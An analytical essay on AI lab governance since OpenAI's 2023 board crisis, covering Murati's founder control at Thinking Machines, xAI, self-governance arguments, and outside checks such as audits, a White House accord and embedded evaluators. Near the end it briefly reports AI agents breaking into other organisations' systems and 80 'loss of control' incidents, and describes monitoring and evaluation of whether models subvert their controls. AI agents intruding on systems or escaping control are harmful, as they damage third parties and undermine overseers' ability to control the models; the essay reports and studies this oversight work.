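These terms come from documents that circulated before the deal closed. Thinking Machines did not comment, and it raised $2bn at a valuation of $12bn, not the $10bn in the documents, so other terms may also have changed. If the veto powers described in The Information's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* did not change, Murati can block a sale of the company, the dismissal of an executive or a decision on executives' pay, presumably including her own unless she abstains.

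### The co-founders leave

The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*, based mainly on people familiar with the events, describes a January 2026 meeting at which three colleagues challenged Murati. Co-founders Barret Zoph, who was chief technology officer, and Luke Metz came with Sam Schoenholz, another employee. They told Murati that they disagreed with the company's direction and were considering leaving. They also asked her to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions, which she held.

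Two days later Murati fired Zoph, and within hours all three had agreed to rejoin OpenAI. She told staff that there had been problems with Zoph's performance, trust and conduct. Zoph called this false and said the company had dismissed him only after it learned he was leaving. The three had been talking to OpenAI and Meta for weeks, so their request may have been more a last condition for staying than a bid for power.

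The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* counts five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Some investors were "rattled", and a planned funding round at a $50bn valuation was in doubt. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had left for Meta the previous autumn, leaving three of the original six co-founders after that week. Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026, so two remain if nobody else has left. Her departure is weak evidence about governance. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that she had been seriously ill for months and wanted a less pressured job.

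The structure worked in one sense, because a dispute over who should run the research ended in two days and the chief executive stayed. OpenAI's investors would have much preferred that in 2023, when their company went through three leaders in a weekend. But Murati's voting control could not stop the people she was arguing with from leaving. In Albert Hirschman's terms, founder control weakens voice, the ability to push for change from within, but leaves exit available. At an ordinary start-up, Zoph could have taken his case to the directors with some hope of winning, but under the reported terms an appeal to the board would have been pointless without Murati's agreement.

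The departures also weakened one of the investors' reasons for accepting the deal. Don Butler of the venture firm Thomvest told Garfinkle that if Thinking Machines failed, a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion or two to take over the team. Investors would then recover their money through their liquidation preference, the right to be paid first when a company is sold, and anything above that was a bet on the next Google. But OpenAI hired the people it wanted without buying the company, and a liquidation preference is worth nothing without a sale.

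### What Murati says about control

In a June 2026 interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Murati whether the public should trust Altman (partial transcript in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, 2026). Murati answered that "the structure of governance and decision making should not hinge on one person". She wanted checks and balances because even well-intentioned people make mistakes and misjudge the consequences of their decisions.

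This is hard to reconcile with a board vote that outweighs everyone else's. The most charitable reading is that Murati was talking about the industry, not her own boardroom. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) likewise presents her as objecting to a few people making the big decisions about AI. She proposed sharing knowledge and tools so that more people could judge for themselves, and said this was partly why her lab is relatively open. Openness lets outsiders criticise a lab but not stop it, and if the reported terms still apply, nobody inside Thinking Machines can stop Murati either.

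Her account of the crisis is more specific. She stood by the feedback she had given the directors about Altman, and thought OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded if she had not acted afterwards. In hindsight, she would have asked more about the transition plan, because there wasn't one. She also faulted the lack of transparency and the failure to bring the team along. Her complaints were about how the board carried out the dismissal, and she did not argue that a board should be unable to dismiss a founder.

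### xAI and the control Musk already had

Elon Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in March 2023, eight months before the crisis. Fan and Nguyen attribute its structure, like Anthropic's, partly to concerns about AI safety. In August 2025, CNBC reported that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, according to state records. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose.

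Dropping its public benefit corporation status probably changed little at xAI in practice, since mainly shareholders can enforce such a company's purpose, and Musk was the dominant shareholder. But it shows that the status offers little protection when one person controls the votes that can remove it. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general of a change to its mission, and Anthropic's Trust elects most of the company's directors. At xAI, nobody in a comparable position could object.

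xAI then absorbed Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. Musk ran the companies on both sides of each deal. In such a case, minority shareholders depend on independent directors to check that the price is fair, and Fan and Nguyen had already singled out his conflicts of interest for discussion in their study of xAI. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 with Musk still in control. A decision to hold back one of xAI's models now belongs to a group that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and a director with doubts about the model would have to persuade the person who controls all three businesses.

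Musk's preference for control long predates the crisis. OpenAI said in 2024 that, during the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit arm, he had wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. OpenAI was fighting him in court when it said this, but the claim is consistent with how he has run his companies since the negotiations.

### Did the crisis teach founders to keep control?

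The timing supports the idea, as does the form of Murati's reported vote. Founders usually protect themselves with extra votes as shareholders. Her terms went further and protected her inside the boardroom, where Altman had lost. Greg Sands, an investor with 25 years' experience, told Garfinkle that he had first seen a similar arrangement in another deal just before he read about Murati's. Murati had been interim chief executive during OpenAI's boardroom coup, so she had probably thought about such coups.

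Neither Murati's interview nor SSI's founding statement presents founder control as a lesson of 2023, and Sutskever did not describe SSI's structure as a defence against directors. He had himself used a board's power against a founder, so he may not share Altman's view of what went wrong. Shear's one clear statement on governance also points away from founder control. When he took over OpenAI, he promised an independent investigation and said he would push for significant governance changes if they proved necessary. He held the job for about two days and had no part in the original quarrel, so Softmax would be a weak test of whether the crisis led founders to seek control, whatever terms he agreed with its investors.

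The bargaining explanation has better evidence. The Information reported that venture capitalists were "pulling out all the stops" to invest in AI founders, especially former executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sands said Murati had "extreme leverage" because of her ability and the size of the opportunity. He saw the weighted vote as a solution to an old problem unrelated to Altman. As a company raises money, each new lead investor tends to want a board seat, until investors outnumber the founders and independent directors. The similar deal he had seen was for a defence AI start-up.

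Founder control has also spread well beyond AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns explain why investors stopped objecting to founder control, but they don't show that control causes success, because stronger companies can insist on better terms for their founders.

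Comparing founders separates the two explanations a little further. If the crisis were the main cause, founders who were at OpenAI during it should have taken more control than those who were not. Musk and Anthropic's seven founders, who also hold a majority of the general shareholder vote, were all outside OpenAI in 2023. Sutskever was inside, and his company has been publicly described only as regular. Only Murati fits the pattern well. Founders would probably have kept control of the new labs without the crisis, which plausibly explains at most why Murati wanted that control on the board itself.

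The crisis may have led some investors to prefer a founder with a permanent voting majority to a mission-driven board, even if they have to give up a vote. OpenAI's backers had no board seats, and a few directors they had not chosen nearly wiped out their money in five days. Investors have at least met the founder, who usually has most of their own wealth in the same company. This is a guess about motives, and none of the investors who spoke to Garfinkle mentioned OpenAI's board.

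### What founder control solves

The best argument for founder control comes from the theory of amoral drift, in which small shareholders sell to a bidder who will run the company harmfully because none of them feels responsible for the outcome. A founder with a veto cannot avoid responsibility this way, because the sale happens only if she agrees. Founder control should protect decisions like SSI's refusal of Meta's offer. Investors who could double their money in a year might have wanted to accept, but a founder who controlled the votes would not have needed their approval to refuse.

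A founder who wants three more months of safety testing can likewise impose the delay at once, without persuading a committee or waiting for trustees to find new directors. If the founder wants to stop a release, founder control is the fastest way to do it of all the structures labs have tried.

Founder control also reduces the kind of confusion that damaged OpenAI in November 2023. Staff, suppliers and investors know who is in charge, and a rival faction has little to gain by lobbying directors. Justin Stevens of the investment firm Overlap Holdings told Garfinkle that such terms sometimes just write down what is already true, because the founder is running the company anyway. OpenAI would have avoided a lot of trouble if its documents had matched its actual balance of power, but they would then have had to state that the nonprofit was not in control.

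### What it leaves without a check

All of these advantages depend on the founder's judgement and honesty, both of which were in dispute at OpenAI. When the directors asked Murati about Altman, her answers contributed to his removal, which lasted five days. If an executive gave the directors of Thinking Machines the same answers about Murati, the directors could not act on them unless she has given up the reported vote. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board", so he doubted that many investors would agree to one.

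The table compares who could dismiss the chief executive under four sets of rules.

| | Votes needed on the board | Could anyone replace the board? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Four of six directors, in two steps | Only the directors themselves |
| Ordinary venture-backed start-up | A majority, often including investors' directors | Yes, the shareholders |
| Anthropic since its listing | Four of seven, if all the seats are full | The Trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose three |
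| Thinking Machines, on the reported terms | No majority without Murati | In practice only the founding team, through its 100-vote shares |

Directors without a majority can still ask questions, put objections on record and resign in public. Murati might also choose not to vote on some matters, as Garfinkle notes. And courts in Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, can hold a controlling shareholder to account for a deal that enriches her at the others' expense. That protects investors' money, but it would not help if a founder misled everyone about a safety test and made no money from it.

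Giving one founder a weighted vote also leaves open what happens if she falls ill, sells her stake or changes her mind about the mission. Anthropic's founders need four of their seven to agree, and their share lapses if too many of them leave. A single founder has no such check, and her successor might inherit the votes without the convictions that persuaded investors to grant them.

The remaining pressure on founders comes from outside, mostly from investors, who Garfinkle reports expect founders to keep earning these terms. If a company does only moderately well, the next investors ask for ordinary governance in return for their money. Thinking Machines may already be negotiating over this. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5bn to $6bn, with Nvidia supplying about half. If Murati keeps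 her vote after losing most of her co-founders, investors are more willing to defer to her than the January departures suggested. If she loses it, the terms will probably give power to the new investors, and Nvidia, as a chipmaker, has no particular reason to use that power to slow a lab down.

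## Does the crisis show that AI labs cannot govern themselves?

Founders with a controlling vote, and the investors who might one day take it from them, owe the public very little. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They had once believed that OpenAI could, but they now thought that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports. They wanted governments to create "effective regulatory frameworks now".

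### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with Toner's later Senate testimony filling some gaps, the argument is roughly this:

1. OpenAI's founders put its mission ahead of profit and gave the directors legal power to insist on it.
2. The directors used that power in November 2023, and people with money at stake forced them to back down.
3. After Altman returned, he regained his board seat and senior safety staff left.
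4. Other labs need the same billions and compete for the same few researchers, so they face the same pressure.
5. A lab's promise to restrain itself is therefore unreliable, and governments have to act.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so even well-meaning companies don't know how much testing is enough. Some then do only as much safety work as the launch date allows. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the same hearing that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. According to TechTarget, he thought the whole industry had an incentive to rush.

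Toner supported regulation before the crisis. IMD noted in November 2023 that, a month earlier, she had called on the US government to act. The crisis seems instead to have changed her confidence in OpenAI's own structure.

### How much one case can show

The weakest step in the argument that AI labs cannot govern themselves is the claim that money reversed Altman's dismissal. Many employees signed the letter at least partly to stop the company from collapsing, and staff at a charity with no investors might also revolt if its board fired a popular leader.

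Having only one case matters less here because Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is unreliable. Suppose someone starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often a board like OpenAI's can enforce its decisions. The chance that the true rate is above r is then 1 − r, so there is a 10% chance that such boards succeed more than nine times in ten. After a single attempt that fails, the chance that the rate is above r becomes (1 − r)², so the 10% falls to 1%.

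That calculation treats November 2023 as a fair test of mission against money. If there is only a 50% chance that it was, the figure is about 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%. The starting assumption is crude, but one failure is clearly enough to make it unwise to rely on a board like OpenAI's. That failure is much weaker evidence about other designs, such as Anthropic's Trust or a committee that can delay a model.

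Later events provide better evidence on both sides. In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop an internal safety rule, its pledge to pause, and nobody's honesty was in dispute. This fits Toner and McCauley's theory more closely than Altman's return does. Against their theory, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally delayed models twice without resistance.

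The last step also assumes that governments would do better. Toner and McCauley partly anticipated this objection. They warned that bad rules could burden small companies and protect the early leaders from competition, and that policymakers had to work independently of the leading labs. Business Insider gave a reason for worry, noting that the US Department of Homeland Security had just set up a 22-member AI safety board that included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

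### If the dispute was only about trust

OpenAI first responded with more self-governance. Two days after the article appeared, the company announced its Safety and Security Committee, six of whose nine members were employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Two days is too short for the article to have been the main cause.

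Bret Taylor and Larry Summers then replied in *The Economist*. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they cited the new committee and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, and said the company supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence". They also repeated WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Sceptics can use this finding to argue that if the directors and Altman fell out over trust, nobody chose profit over safety that weekend, and the episode is no evidence of whether labs can manage dangerous technology.

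The sceptics are right that no model's release was at stake. But the directors distrusted Altman because they depended on him for information, and a regulator relying on what a company chooses to report would be in the same position. Toner argued that without audits, lawmakers have to rely on companies' own accounts of what they are doing and why it is safe. A dispute over trust is therefore a fairly good argument for laws that get information out of labs, but a poor one for government control over releases.

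### Why labs would still need boards

A different reply is that regulation can't replace a lab's own safeguards, because outsiders can find a problem but people inside have to fix it. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, writes in *Fortune* that when an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model, the developer must decide whether to test further, correct it or restrict the release (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Within the lab, only a board or a committee with real authority can overrule a chief executive who wants to release the model anyway.

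Toner's own premise supports this reply. If nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is, legislators can't set a safe limit in law the way they can for a pollutant. They have to leave much of the judgement to the labs and check how the labs exercise it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a more general argument from Hart and Zingales that governments can never regulate precisely enough to make companies bear all the harm they cause. Some harm is also easier to avoid than to repair, so it matters who decides at the start.

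Toner's proposals are consistent with this. She asked for disclosure requirements, licensed auditors, legal protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability and more technical staff in government. Under all of these, companies would still make their own decisions, but outsiders could see those decisions better.

### Four outside checks

Four checks introduced since 2025 cover some of what the old OpenAI board was supposed to do, mainly finding out what is happening inside a lab.

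| | Does it bind the lab? | What outsiders learn | Did anyone link it to the 2023 crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's whistleblower rules | Yes | Staff can report to the attorney general, who publishes anonymised summaries from 2027 | Indirectly, because Toner had asked Congress for similar protection |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Yes | The verdict of an outside auditor, if the developer has to publish it | No known link |
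| White House accord | No | Nothing directly, since reports go to a board committee | No known link, though the committee resembles OpenAI's |
| Embedded evaluators | Only through pledges and contracts | Published findings, with redactions | No known link |

**Whistleblowers.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most capable models from silencing or punishing certain staff who report dangers. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors had no comparable arrangement in 2023. Under the act, a report must not go to any officer or director accused in it.

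However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. It would probably not have covered Mira Murati's complaints about how Altman treated his executives.

The push for whistleblower protections is linked to the crisis, but only loosely. Toner asked the Senate in September 2024 for clear legal channels for raising safety concerns, and *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Luskin, 2024) presented the hearing as a reason to pass a whistleblower law. OpenAI's exit agreements and the employees' "Right to Warn" letter concerned whistleblowing more directly, so they were probably more important than the boardroom fight.

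Toner called for "AI auditors" in a 2024 TED talk so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework" (OODAloop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*). Illinois now requires safety audits, and new laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California's process resembles Toner's proposal for an authority that licenses auditors, although she wanted a federal one. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would combine outside evaluation with requirements for risk management and corporate governance.

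Crowell & Moring attributes the wave of state laws partly to more powerful models and recent break-ins by AI agents, and does not mention OpenAI's old board. The public also learns less from audits than the word suggests. Toner described them as a middle ground between secrecy and openness, in which a company shows confidential material to a vetted outsider who checks that the company is telling the truth. The public gets the outsider's verdict and has to trust it.

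### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models in training and in use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive both the internal and external reports. The committee must also make sure managers fix the problems reported, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

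The accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It resembles the commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, which Taylor and Summers cited in OpenAI's defence. The signatories will also meet regularly to set the standards themselves. Toner and McCauley had warned against the leading labs being this closely involved in making the rules.

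The biggest gap Desai identifies is that the accord does not define who counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two labs could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited assessment she recommends, but her point holds because nothing in the accord would stop a firm from auditing controls it had helped to design.

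The board committee is the part of the accord closest to the lessons of 2023. If an outside auditor reports straight to directors, they no longer depend entirely on the chief executive's account. OpenAI already had such a committee, and when it became independent in September 2024, Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* guessed that the company wanted to restore confidence after the failed attempt to remove Altman. The reporter's guess was about OpenAI, not the accord. OpenAI's committee also has more power than the accord requires, since it can delay a release.

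### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. That summer, both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic went first, in October, by giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture were off limits (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other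 evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's first report under these terms came out on 5 November and assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, though they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they did with the OpenAI board's November 2023 announcement.

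OpenAI announced its version on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines protocols that cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which the accord lacks. The access is more limited than Anthropic gives METR. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the announcements.

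Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". The right is valuable because a refusal would be informative. But an executive in Murati's position in 2023 might not be on the list of people Apollo could meet, and Apollo is there to study whether models subvert their controls, not whether managers mislead directors.

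In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but left out the stronger pledge. Both labs also choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement when the contracts expire. Toner's licensed auditors would differ mainly in that a lab could not choose to go without one.

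In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, a year after setting conditions on its restructuring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His claims are close to what Toner and McCauley alleged in 2024, though no court has yet tested them. Like Musk's lawsuit, a trial could force OpenAI to disclose internal records that it would not show an invited evaluator.
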